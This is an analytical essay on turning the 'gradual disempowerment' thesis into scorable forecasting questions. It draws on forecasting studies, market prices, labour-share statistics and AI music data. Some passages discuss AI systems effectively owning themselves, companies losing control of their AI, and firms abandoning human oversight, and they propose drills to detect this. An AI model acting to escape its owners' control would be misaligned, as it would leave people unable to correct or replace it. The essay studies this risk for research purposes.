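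Neither the 2025 paper nor any of these replies includes a list of falsifiers. The best defence is that the field is too young to have such a list. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in these subjects and says he hopes sociologists, historians and economists will be provoked into doing better. A falsifier built on a poor definition can make people abandon a true claim. For example, if the authors had used his suggestion about sexually transmitted diseases as the test of their thesis, a steady infection rate would have refuted it, even though people can keep dating after losing all political influence.

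This is a good reason not to commit to exact thresholds too early, but a weaker reason to leave out conditional falsifiers, which anyone can write now and revise later. Waiting is also risky because, as Duvenaud himself said, people may agree after a social disaster that something went wrong but disagree completely about what it was. Some think the pandemic showed that public health authorities did too little, and others that they did far too much. If AI causes a similar disaster before proponents and critics have said what they expect, both may treat it as confirming their views.

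Duvenaud seems to want claims that others can attack. At a conference he helped organise in 2025, one speaker argued that competition between states limits how much they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant answered with a game-theory model in which two rival powers reach a stable equilibrium and still spend a lot on welfare. Duvenaud was delighted that someone had stated a position clearly enough to be rebutted. The two claims may be compatible if the pressure on welfare grows with the number of competing powers, in which case citizens should do better in a world with two AI superpowers than in one with ten.

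## Forecasting questions that others have written

Proponents haven't written falsifiers for the thesis, but forecasters working on other AI risks have written questions with thresholds and dates. The question that sounds most like the thesis comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. Each named events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions.

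### Administrative disempowerment by 2030

One expert described a warning shot in which AI locks many people "out of control of their own destiny" in some area of administration, for instance by putting them on a blacklist, and the response is inadequate. The resulting question resolves positively if AI systems do at least one of these things in some country by 2030:

| Area | What AI systems must do | For how long | The institute's comparison |
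|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Keep at least 1% of the population from a non-trivial part of their financial assets, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Voting | In a liberal democracy, stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting, or throw out their votes | One national election | Felony convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
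| Movement | Restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents, for instance through flight bans or revoked passports | Three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Internet | Cut more than 10% of the population off from the internet, or from legal parts of it | Three months | None |
| Housing and work | Legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain types or areas of housing or employment | A year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

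These criteria are far more precise than anything in the 2025 paper, but they don't specify how much of the decision AI has to make. If software flags a bank account and a clerk approves the freeze, it is unclear whether that counts as AI keeping the owner from the money. This could matter because the first threshold isn't far from what banks already do. If each of the 800,000 British accounts belonged to a different person, the freezes affected about 1.2% of the population, though many presumably lasted less than a year.

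The question is most relevant to the thesis's claims about the state, because a government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation could more easily shut them out of banks, elections and airports. Losing these freedoms would also be a step towards absolute disempowerment.

The question covers little of the rest of the thesis. Wages could fall to a tenth of national income and elections could stop affecting policy without meeting any of the criteria. The lockouts also need to last only months to count, whereas the thesis is about a lasting loss.

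The final criteria omit the expert's condition that the response be inadequate, which was the part closest to the thesis. McCaslin and colleagues say they sometimes removed conditions to make questions simpler and more probable. Without this condition, the question would resolve positively if AI wrongly barred 5% of a country's voters and parliament scrapped the system a month later, even though people had shown that they were still in charge. It would also resolve positively if a dictator used AI to ground 4% of the population. That case would fit the 2025 paper no better than it fits Roger's prediction that power will concentrate in some humans.

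A negative result would be very weak evidence against the thesis. Suppose believers in the thesis give the event a 15% chance and sceptics give it 8%. A positive result would be nearly twice as likely if the believers are right, but a negative one would be only slightly less likely (85% versus 92%, a likelihood ratio of 0.92).

### How much an answer is worth

McCaslin and colleagues rate each question by its value of information, which measures how much the answer would change a person's forecast on average. If *U* is extinction by 2100 and *c* is the event in the question, then

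Value = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*))

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

P(*U* | *c*) is the person's probability of extinction if the event happens. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the new probability *q* moves away from the old one *p*. A question would have the maximum value, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), if its answer revealed whether extinction would happen. The institute reports each question's value as a percentage of this maximum.

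One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the chance of extinction to 10% if administrative disempowerment happened. If it didn't happen, the chance of extinction would have to fall to about 0.05% to keep the overall chance at 0.1%. The formula then gives the question a value of 0.0020 out of a possible 0.0079, or 25% of the maximum. A very unlikely event can therefore make a valuable question if it would change the forecast enough.

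Both experts and superforecasters rated administrative disempowerment as the most informative of the questions resolving by 2030, but the evidence for this ranking is thin. The eight superforecasters gave the event a 16% chance on average, and the question scored 3.55% of the maximum. Without the person in the example, the average score would have been about 0.5%. Three of the other seven wouldn't change their forecast if the event happened, and one would lower it. Two months earlier, quick answers from the person in the example had implied a score of only 1.8%.

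Only five experts rated the question. They gave the event a 37% chance and would have nearly doubled their estimate of extinction risk if it happened. The question's average score was 1.26%. With so few experts, none of the differences between questions was statistically significant.

The scores also measure how well a question predicts extinction, which may be quite different from how well it predicts a loss of human influence. Another question would resolve positively if the share of the world's population living in autocracies rose by 40% by 2050, or if corruption in the United States or the EU became much worse. It scored only about 0.25% with both groups, but someone who cared about human influence, whether or not people went extinct, might rank it near the top.

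### What the public sites say

The institute posted the question, titled *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, on two forecasting sites. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the probability was 34%, but only five people had traded, staking 65 units in total. On Metaculus, 16 forecasters gave 7.9%.

Manifold's version also omits the original's condition that frozen assets count only if someone in the country deployed or contracted the AI. A foreign AI-run cyberattack on a country's banks might therefore count on Manifold but not in the original.

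One commenter on Manifold objected that most people would take "administrative disempowerment" to mean AI completely taking over a national government, such as through blackmail or deadly force. The gradual disempowerment thesis describes neither this nor the institute's lockouts, though the word "disempowerment" is used for all three.

In a second Manifold market, *Conditional on the following events, before 2100*, the chance of near-extinction was 34% if administrative disempowerment happens and 8% if it doesn't. The chance of administrative disempowerment was also 34%, which implies an overall risk of near-extinction of about 17%. But in the same market, the chance of near-extinction was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall risk can't be above 13%. These prices are inconsistent and only two people had traded, so they are not worth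 using as evidence.

### Questions closer to the thesis

Several of the institute's less prominent questions come closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, although the institute wrote them before the 2025 paper. Most of these questions have more than one possible outcome, and the table gives the most relevant one for each.

| Subject and date | One way to resolve positively | Part of the thesis | Weakness |
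|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous purchasing, 2030 | An executive of a company with at least $500 million in revenue says AI does 40% of its purchasing on its own | Unsupervised spending by AI | One company is enough |
| AI executives, 2050 | Three executives of large US companies say AI does 90% of some top executive's former job | Control of companies | Owners may still be able to overrule the AI |
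| Reliance on AI, 2050 | At least 2% of Americans strongly agree that they rely on an AI for nearly every important decision and that it knows what is best for them | Culture and personal judgement | 2% is a small minority |
| Time with AI, 2070 | Over half of US adults say they communicate more with AI than with people outside work | Relationships with AI | Measures time, not influence |
| Control of the world, 2050 | Over 60% of people in the three richest countries say one AI system has more control than the richest country's government | Influence over states | The thesis doesn't need one dominant system |
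| Growth without wellbeing, 2050 | The world economy grows by over 15% a year for five years while Europeans' reported wellbeing falls by 30% and another measure, such as the suicide rate, passes a set level | Absolute disempowerment | Misses people who are comfortable but powerless |

The first two questions resemble indicators that the paper named without thresholds. McCaslin and colleagues' two groups disagreed about how informative the question on autonomous purchasing was. Superforecasters rated it the least informative of the 2030 questions, at 0.02% of the maximum, while the few experts who rated it ranked it second most informative, at 0.98%.

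### The adversarial collaboration

A forecasting question can be informative to both sides of a disagreement without bringing their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it involved eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried experts were recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community.

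The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over the project, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason their estimates changed. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

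One of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. If each question closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving the disagreement would take 14 questions. Even that assumes the questions are independent, which the institute doubts.

#### Why one question does so little

Invented numbers can illustrate what makes a question good at closing the gap between two people's risk estimates. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 21% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 20 points. They disagree about whether some event will happen by 2030, and an observer who averages their forecasts gives it a 50% chance.

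| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 80% | 24% | 9% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Gap | | 21 points | 8.5 points |

The observer expects a gap of 14.75 points, so this question would close about a quarter of the disagreement. If both people had given the event a 50% chance, the expected gap would still be 20 points, however much the answer would change their views (unless it would make them swap sides). A question can reduce the average gap in percentage points only if the two people give the event different probabilities.

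The institute's own measure of disagreement, the value of discrimination, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of percentage points, but it leads to a similar conclusion, that the two groups' short-term expectations explained little of their disagreement about 2100. The institute adds that if a single question could resolve a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

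#### What this implies for a quick test

A quick test of gradual disempowerment seems unlikely. Proponents and critics expect many of the same things in the near term, such as more automation and some public resistance. The collaboration found that near-term economic effects of AI, which a proponent might hope to use as early evidence, weren't strong cruxes. In the conditional trees study, the worried experts found questions about 2050 to 2070 much more informative than those about 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63%.

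The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. A typical sceptic therefore seems to expect humans to remain the main force for some 350 years after AI surpasses them at most cognitive work.

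Some sceptics argued that physical abilities matter too, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. If they are right, people would remain necessary for much longer than the cognitive forecast suggests, and implicit alignment could survive. This view comes close to denying gradual disempowerment, and no question that resolves by 2030 can test it.

These forecasts date from shortly after the release of GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to what either group believes now. The finding about method should last longer, but it comes from participants who disagreed about a catastrophe by 2100, whereas Greenblatt and Kulveit disagree about what people would do with aligned AI. Two people who disagree about that but agree about the speed of AI progress might find better questions. The institute's method would work for them if they replaced extinction with an agreed definition of lost influence,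 but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Newer work

Newer surveys have collected more forecasts but have not repeated this search for cruxes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), also from the institute, repeatedly surveys experts about AI. The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030 and to be a daily companion to 15% of adults. The second figure is relevant to the paper's indicator on relationships between people and AI, but neither figure shows whether people are gaining or losing influence.

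*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but expected annual economic growth of only 2.5% and a small fall in the share of people in the labour force, in line with an ageing population. Respondents also forecast what would happen if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The thesis needs conditional questions like this about political influence as well as growth and jobs.

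Some researchers have also tried to make adversarial collaborations less time-consuming. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried using language models to organise the information, structure the debate and suggest experiments in a psychological dispute. If this works well, proponents and critics of gradual disempowerment might not need to spend 80 hours each on a collaboration.

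### What Metaculus asks

Metaculus doesn't seem to have run a question on the thesis itself by December 2026, even though Deger Turan, who heads the site, is one of the 2025 paper's authors. The question closest in name is the institute's question about administrative disempowerment. Turan knew that project too, since McCaslin and colleagues thank him for comments on their report.

The 21 questions in Metaculus's AI Diffusion Index are about how quickly society will integrate AI through 2030, so the objection to adoption metrics applies to them. The eight in its AGI 2030 Readiness Index are about preparation for AGI. The 40 questions in the US Democracy Threat Index are about people's influence over the state, but threats to democracy can have causes unrelated to AI.

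Individual questions on the site vary in the same way. One from its AI Diffusion community, *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI as "mature" in 2029?* (2025), measures only self-reported adoption. Three people had answered it, with an estimate of 75.4%.

Other questions are about whether the economy still needs people. In *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024), 32 forecasters gave a 1% chance. A fall that large would mean that most adults were not working, which would help to meet the conditions under which the thesis's predictions can be tested.

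#### Labour's share of income

The most useful forecasts for the thesis may be those in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which covers the US economy up to 2035. These were its median forecasts on 5 December 2026:

| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | 57.8% | 55.7% |
| Employment, change since 2025 | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| Median hourly wage, change since 2025 | +1.5% | +3.0% |
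| Labour productivity, change since 2025 | +15.4% | +27.5% |
| Workers who use AI daily | 52% | 67% |

Metaculus gave labour's starting share as 62.1% when it launched the hub. The forecasters therefore expect workers to earn slightly more by 2035 while receiving a smaller share of a larger economy. This is a mild form of relative economic disempowerment, at least for people who own little capital. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Turan, 2026), Turan discussed a related "wage paradox", in which fewer jobs may come with higher wages.

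The middle half of the combined forecast for labour's share in 2035 runs from 51% to 60%, so the forecasters see about a 25% chance of a share below 51%. A proponent who expects AI to replace workers faster could publish a higher probability for that outcome. But many critics of the thesis also expect labour's share to fall, so even a large fall would mostly support the expectation of rapid automation.

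#### Questions tied to AGI

Metaculus also has a series about the world five years after AGI, whenever that arrives, which suits a thesis that makes conditional claims. The forecast for world economic growth at that point is 7.4% a year, well above Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario but below the 18% in their fast scenarios. The series also covers extreme poverty and inequality in the United States. Poverty measures welfare, and the usual measure of inequality describes how income is divided among people, so measured inequality could stay the same while AI systems came to control most of the economy.

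*Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (will_aldred, 2024), which 36 people had answered, comes closest to a question about influence. It could still miss the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which countries hold elections but no longer need their voters. Five years may also be too short for a gradual process to show, since AGI could exist for some time before it replaced most workers, soldiers and officials.

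## Scoring the main claims on evidence to late 2026

Forecasters haven't tested the thesis directly, but its main claims can be rewritten as questions they could answer. The table shows grades for five of these claims. Each side would still have to supply its own probabilities.

| Claim | What the literature supplies | What is missing | Grade | Condition met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
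| Labour's share falls | Indicator, condition and a rough threshold | A data series, a firmer threshold and a time limit | Scorable after repair | No |
| Wages rise, then collapse | Indicator and the shape of the curve | The size of the fall, a sign of rapid automation and a time limit | Scorable after repair | No |
| AI takes over cultural production | Two conflicting indicators and a threshold of half | A choice between them, a date and a source | Scorable after repair | Apparently yes, for recorded music |
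| Firms that keep strict oversight lose ground | Direction and condition | A definition of strict oversight, the size of the disadvantage, a time limit and a source | Scorable after heavy repair | Possibly in narrow areas such as trading |
| AI systems gain rights or decision power in practice | A rough description | Nearly everything | Not scorable, though a narrower claim about legal rights would be | None stated |

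None of the five claims can be scored as written. A claim whose condition hasn't been met has not been tested.

### Labour's share falls

Kulveit and colleagues predict that if AI labour replaces human labour, money will by default stop flowing "mainly" to workers. "Mainly" suggests more than half, but by one measure American workers' share is already below that. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year 2026 is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

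Other measures give different answers:

| Measure of labour's share in the US | Recent value |
|---|---|
| Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6% |
| Labour's share of nonfarm business output | 52.8% |
| Labour's share of national income, as used by Metaculus | 62.1% |

The gap exists partly because gross domestic income includes the money needed to replace worn-out buildings and machines, while national income leaves it out. So someone who predicts a share "below 50%" without naming a series could already be right or 12 points away.

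The second series is the most convenient for a forecasting question because the same quarterly release reports hours worked and output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. Kulveit and colleagues, using a different dataset, call the US labour share "remarkably stable" at around 60%, a description that hardly fits this series.

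The share has probably fallen further since. In the wider business sector, which includes farms, it fell at an annual rate of 2.9% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* series. If the nonfarm share fell equally fast, it is now about 52.4%.

A question also has to specify which release counts. The bureau first put the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1%, a record low according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site. It later revised the figure to 53.7% (Quartz, 2026). A question about whether the share would be below 54% would have resolved "no" on the first estimate and "yes" on the revision. The bureau also revises older figures. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, so 54.1% could be a new record only if the bureau had since raised that older figure.

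None of this tests the conditional claim, because AI hasn't replaced human labour on a large scale. People in nonfarm businesses worked 0.2% more hours in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The fall in labour's share also has other explanations. GDN Online points to weaker unions and globalisation over several decades. Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) cites the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the productivity gains behind the latest fall mostly predate AI. That report is second-hand, but the decline was under way long before today's AI, so it must have had other causes for most of its duration.

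A repaired question might be:

> Suppose hours worked in US nonfarm businesses fall to half their 2025 level while output stays at or above its 2025 level. Within the next five years, will labour's share of that output be below 30% for four quarters in a row, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimates?

If half the hours produced the same output and real hourly pay stayed the same, labour's share would fall from 52.8% to 26.4%. Hourly pay would have to double to keep the share where it is. The question therefore tests whether remaining workers gain enough to offset the work that others lose. The share has fallen by about 0.42 percentage points a year since 2000 and at that rate would reach 30% around 2080, so the existing trend alone wouldn't produce a "yes" any time soon.

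### Wages rise, then collapse

The paper's first figure shows the shape of this prediction but not how far wages fall or when. American wages have recently moved little in either direction. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026), average hourly earnings after inflation were 1.2% higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, but 0.8% lower in May and 0.2% lower in July on the same measure. In October they were unchanged from the month before, because pay and prices both rose by 0.4%.

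A jump in oil prices, which Shopifreaks mentions, is a simpler explanation for a few months of flat pay than that pay has reached the top of the curve. The collapse in the figure comes from unusually fast automation, which should also show up as unusually fast growth in output per hour. *Productivity and Costs* puts that growth at 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947.

The repaired question needs a sign that automation has sped up:

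> Suppose US labour productivity grows by at least 5% a year for three years in a row. Within the next ten years, will real hourly compensation rise above its 2025 level and then fall at least 30% below its peak?

The first part matters because a fall without an earlier rise would fit a different prediction. The 30% threshold is well below the fall that the model behind the figure can produce. In Korinek and Suh's formula, the wage falls by 69% if capital stays at 9.2 while the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 80% to 90%. A smaller threshold would risk counting an ordinary burst of inflation as a collapse.

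The same formula shows that labour's share can fall long before wages do. Dividing the wage by output gives

labour's share = (1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²)

where Φ is again the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* is the capital stock. If Φ rises from 61% to 80% while capital doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, the wage rises by 19%, but labour's share falls from about 65% to 37%. If Φ then reaches 90% and the wage collapses, the share is down to 10%. So a proponent who expects wages to collapse in the late 2030s should expect labour's share to fall steeply several years earlier, and can say now by how much. If wages collapsed while the share held steady, something other than this model would have to explain it.

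### AI takes over cultural production

Kulveit and colleagues describe this claim in two ways. In their scenario for relative disempowerment, AI systems might generate the majority of cultural artifacts, which is about production. But the indicator they propose is AI's share of "widely-consumed content", which is about consumption. Deezer, a French music streaming service that detects and labels AI-generated tracks, has data on both:

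| What we count | AI's share on Deezer | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks uploaded, on peak days | Over 50% | Yes |
| Streams | 1–3% | No |
| Streams without the fraudulent ones | Perhaps 0.15–0.45% | No |
| New users from other services who have AI tracks in their playlists | 43% | No, but close |

The upload and streaming figures come from *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), which Deezer published in October. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. It found that up to 85% of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning the play counts had been manipulated. If the same was true in 2026, real listeners account for as little as 15% of the 1–3%, which gives the third row. The playlist figure comes from a separate announcement (Deezer, 2026), and may include playlists with only one AI track among hundreds.

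Measuring production and measuring consumption therefore lead to opposite verdicts. AI already accounts for a majority of production on some days, but only a very small share of consumption. Consumption is the better test of influence over culture, since songs can change what people think only if people hear them.

Still, the 1–3% share of streams understates how well AI music might do elsewhere. Deezer leaves these tracks out of its recommendations, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share to this. Comparing streams with uploads is also uneven, because people stream music from many decades while uploads are all new. Suppose new releases receive 10% of all streams (an invented figure). If AI tracks made up half of uploads and listeners liked them as much as other new tracks, they would still get only 5% of streams. A share of 1–3% looks less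 negligible next to 5%, though subtracting fraudulent streams would lower it.

Detection errors can't explain the numbers. The company says its tool wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks, so if people also upload 90,000 human-made tracks a day, it would mislabel fewer than nine of them. The count covers only *fully* AI-generated music, so it may leave out a song with an AI melody and a human singer.

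This is the only one of the five claims whose condition seems to have been met, since AI can now make songs that pass for human ones. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by Deezer, 97% couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one. If the task was to judge each song separately, random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so people did worse than chance, presumably because the AI songs sounded human to them. Yet 45% of streaming users in the survey wanted to filter out AI music, so many listeners evidently care who made a song even when they can't hear the difference.

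A repaired question should remove the effects of fraud, old music and Deezer's policy:

> Will fully AI-generated tracks get more than half of the non-fraudulent streams of music released in 2030, on a major service that recommends them on the same terms as other music?

An independent auditor should supply the answer, because Deezer licenses its detector to other companies and so benefits commercially if AI music looks like a large problem. Deezer is also changing what it measures. In July it announced that it would take down AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months, and by the end of 2026 it plans to let users exclude AI music from their searches.

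Even a "yes" would not show that people had lost influence. Listeners who could switch AI music off might leave it on because they like it. The case for cultural disempowerment would be stronger if most listeners had asked for less AI music and the services had kept playing it.

### Firms that keep strict oversight lose ground

The paper gives this claim a direction and a condition. Once AI makes better and faster business decisions, companies with strict human oversight would likely be at a "significant competitive disadvantage". It doesn't say how strict the oversight is or how large the disadvantage would be. One way to fill the gaps is:

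> Five years after AI starts to outperform managers at some type of business decision, will firms where a person still reviews each such decision have closed at least 1.5 times as often as similar firms where nobody does?

The condition may already hold in a few areas. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies have partly handed decisions about trading, logistics and product recommendations to algorithms, so researchers could run a first version of the test there. For business decisions in general, researchers would first have to compare AI with managers on the same cases.

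To answer the question, researchers need to know which firms really supervise their AI. A firm that rubber-stamps every recommendation bears almost none of the cost of oversight. Suppose real oversight lowers profits by 10%, but half of the firms that report having it only rubber-stamp. Oversight would then appear to lower profits by only 5% on average. Auditors could identify the firms that rubber-stamp by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, as suggested earlier for benefit offices.

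The comparison would also be biased if well-run firms gave up oversight early because they understand the technology, or if failing firms gave it up to save on salaries. A better test would use a law that applied only to some firms. For example, if firms with 50 or more employees had to have a person approve AI decisions, researchers could compare firms just above the limit with firms just below it. If many firms stopped hiring at 49 employees, that alone would suggest that oversight was expensive.

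Five years may be too short a test if the benefit of oversight is preventing rare disasters. Suppose dropping human review saves a firm 2% of its annual costs but brings a 5% chance each year of an error that loses it 50% of those costs. The expected loss is 2.5% a year, more than the 2% saved, so review is worth paying for. But 77% of the firms without review would avoid such an error for five years (0.95⁵), and they would look more efficient than their careful rivals. A fair test has to include the firms that failed and, ideally, run for longer than five years.

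If investors judge companies on three-year results, careful firms could also lose funding to less careful ones before the disasters happen. The prediction would then come true even though oversight was worth its cost, an outcome close to what the thesis describes. So the result should be reported at several intervals, such as three, five and ten years.

### AI systems gain rights or decision power in practice

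Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", and Douglas expects AI rights to be the first of Roger's conditions to give way, in practice if not in law. The legal version is easy to turn into a question:

> By the end of 2035, will a national law or a ruling by the highest court in any G20 country allow an AI system to own property that no person or organisation can claim?

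Published laws and judgments would settle whether any AI system has legal rights. But Douglas's prediction could be right even if none does, because a company can lose control of an AI system that has no legal rights.

Owners' control in practice can't be scored at present. Satisfied owners never test it, and owners who try to take control back and fail have reason to keep quiet because the news would hurt the share price. An absence of reported failures could therefore mean either that owners are firmly in charge or that they don't know whether they are.

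Regulators could make the claim scorable with annual drills. They might pick 100 companies at random and require the owners to replace, within a week, the AI system that runs an important function such as purchasing. The indicator would be the share that couldn't do it. A sample this size could miss a low failure rate: if 3% of all companies had lost control, it would include none of them about 5% of the time. The drills would also be expensive, and companies would probably oppose them, so it may be more realistic to begin with public bodies.

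A failed drill wouldn't prove that the AI system had taken power, because a company might be unable to replace it for the same ordinary reasons that banks keep running programs from the 1970s. Regulators would also need to record whether the owners could still change what the system did. If the owners could neither remove nor change it, it would be reasonable to say that the system had decision power in practice.

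### A worked example

Suppose a proponent and a critic both answer a simpler, unconditional question: will labour's share of US nonfarm business output average less than 50% in 2030, by the bureau's first estimates? The proponent gives it a 70% probability and the critic gives it 20%. All probabilities in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Proponent's Brier score | Critic's Brier score | Likelihood ratio |
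|---|---|---|---|
| The share is below 50% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 in the proponent's favour |
| The share is 50% or more | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7 in the critic's favour |

An observer who considered both views equally likely beforehand should give the proponent's view a 78% probability if the share is below 50% and 27% if it isn't, which seems like a large update from one statistic.

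But this critic expected labour's share to hold up. Another critic might expect ordinary automation to keep lowering it, as it has for decades, without people losing their influence. At the average rate of decline since 2000, the share would be about 51% in 2030. At the faster recent rate, about one point in the year to the second quarter of 2026, it would be about 49%. The second critic could reasonably say 60%.

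If the share then fell below 50%, the likelihood ratio between the proponent and this second critic would be 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2, and an observer who started at even odds would move only to 54% in favor of the proponent. The proponent would still have beaten the first critic, but mostly by being right about automation, which the second critic also expected. If the share stayed at 50% or more, the observer would move to 43% in favor of the proponent over the second critic.

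If an observer starts with equal confidence in all three views, a share below 50% would raise the probability of the proponent's view from 33% to 47% and that of ordinary automation from 33% to 40%. The probability of the first critic's view would fall from 33% to 13%, so the result would mainly be evidence against that view.

A lower threshold, an average share of 45% in 2030, separates the proponent from the second critic better. To reach it, the share would have to fall about twice as fast as it did in the past year. Suppose the proponent gives this a 30% probability and the second critic 5%. The result would be informative mainly if the share fell that far, because the likelihood ratio would then be 6 in the proponent's favour, versus only about 1.4 (0.95/0.7) in the critic's favour if it didn't.

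Labour's share measures how much the economy needs workers, not how much influence people have, and no threshold can fix that. A third critic might expect AI to replace workers very quickly and still expect voters and owners to stay in charge. This critic would give the 45% question the same 30% as the proponent, so the outcome couldn't show which of them was right. They would need a second question on which their forecasts differ, such as whether governments will still adopt policies that most voters want.

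### Common errors

Anyone who chooses a threshold after seeing the data can find one that fits. The two tables above contain three measures of labour's share and four of AI music, which makes 12 pairs, and a motivated writer could pick the most alarming or the most reassuring. "Record low" is a particularly tempting threshold because the labour share was at a record low, as first reported, in the third quarter of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026. These records add little evidence that AI is now the cause, because we should expect new lows in a series that has been falling for decades.

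People also often mistake adoption for disempowerment. The 90,000 AI tracks uploaded each day reflect how uploaders use AI, and most of the streams those tracks receive appear to be fraudulent. If Deezer's users can soon exclude AI music from their searches, they will have more control over what they hear, even if uploads double. Likewise, a firm that lets AI choose its suppliers keeps control if it can change the AI's instructions whenever it likes.

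Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat early prosperity as a refutation, because the paper's first figure shows wages rising before they collapse. Refuting the claim about labour's share requires showing that workers still receive most of the income after machines have taken over most of the work. Nobody can show that yet, because hours worked are still rising slightly.
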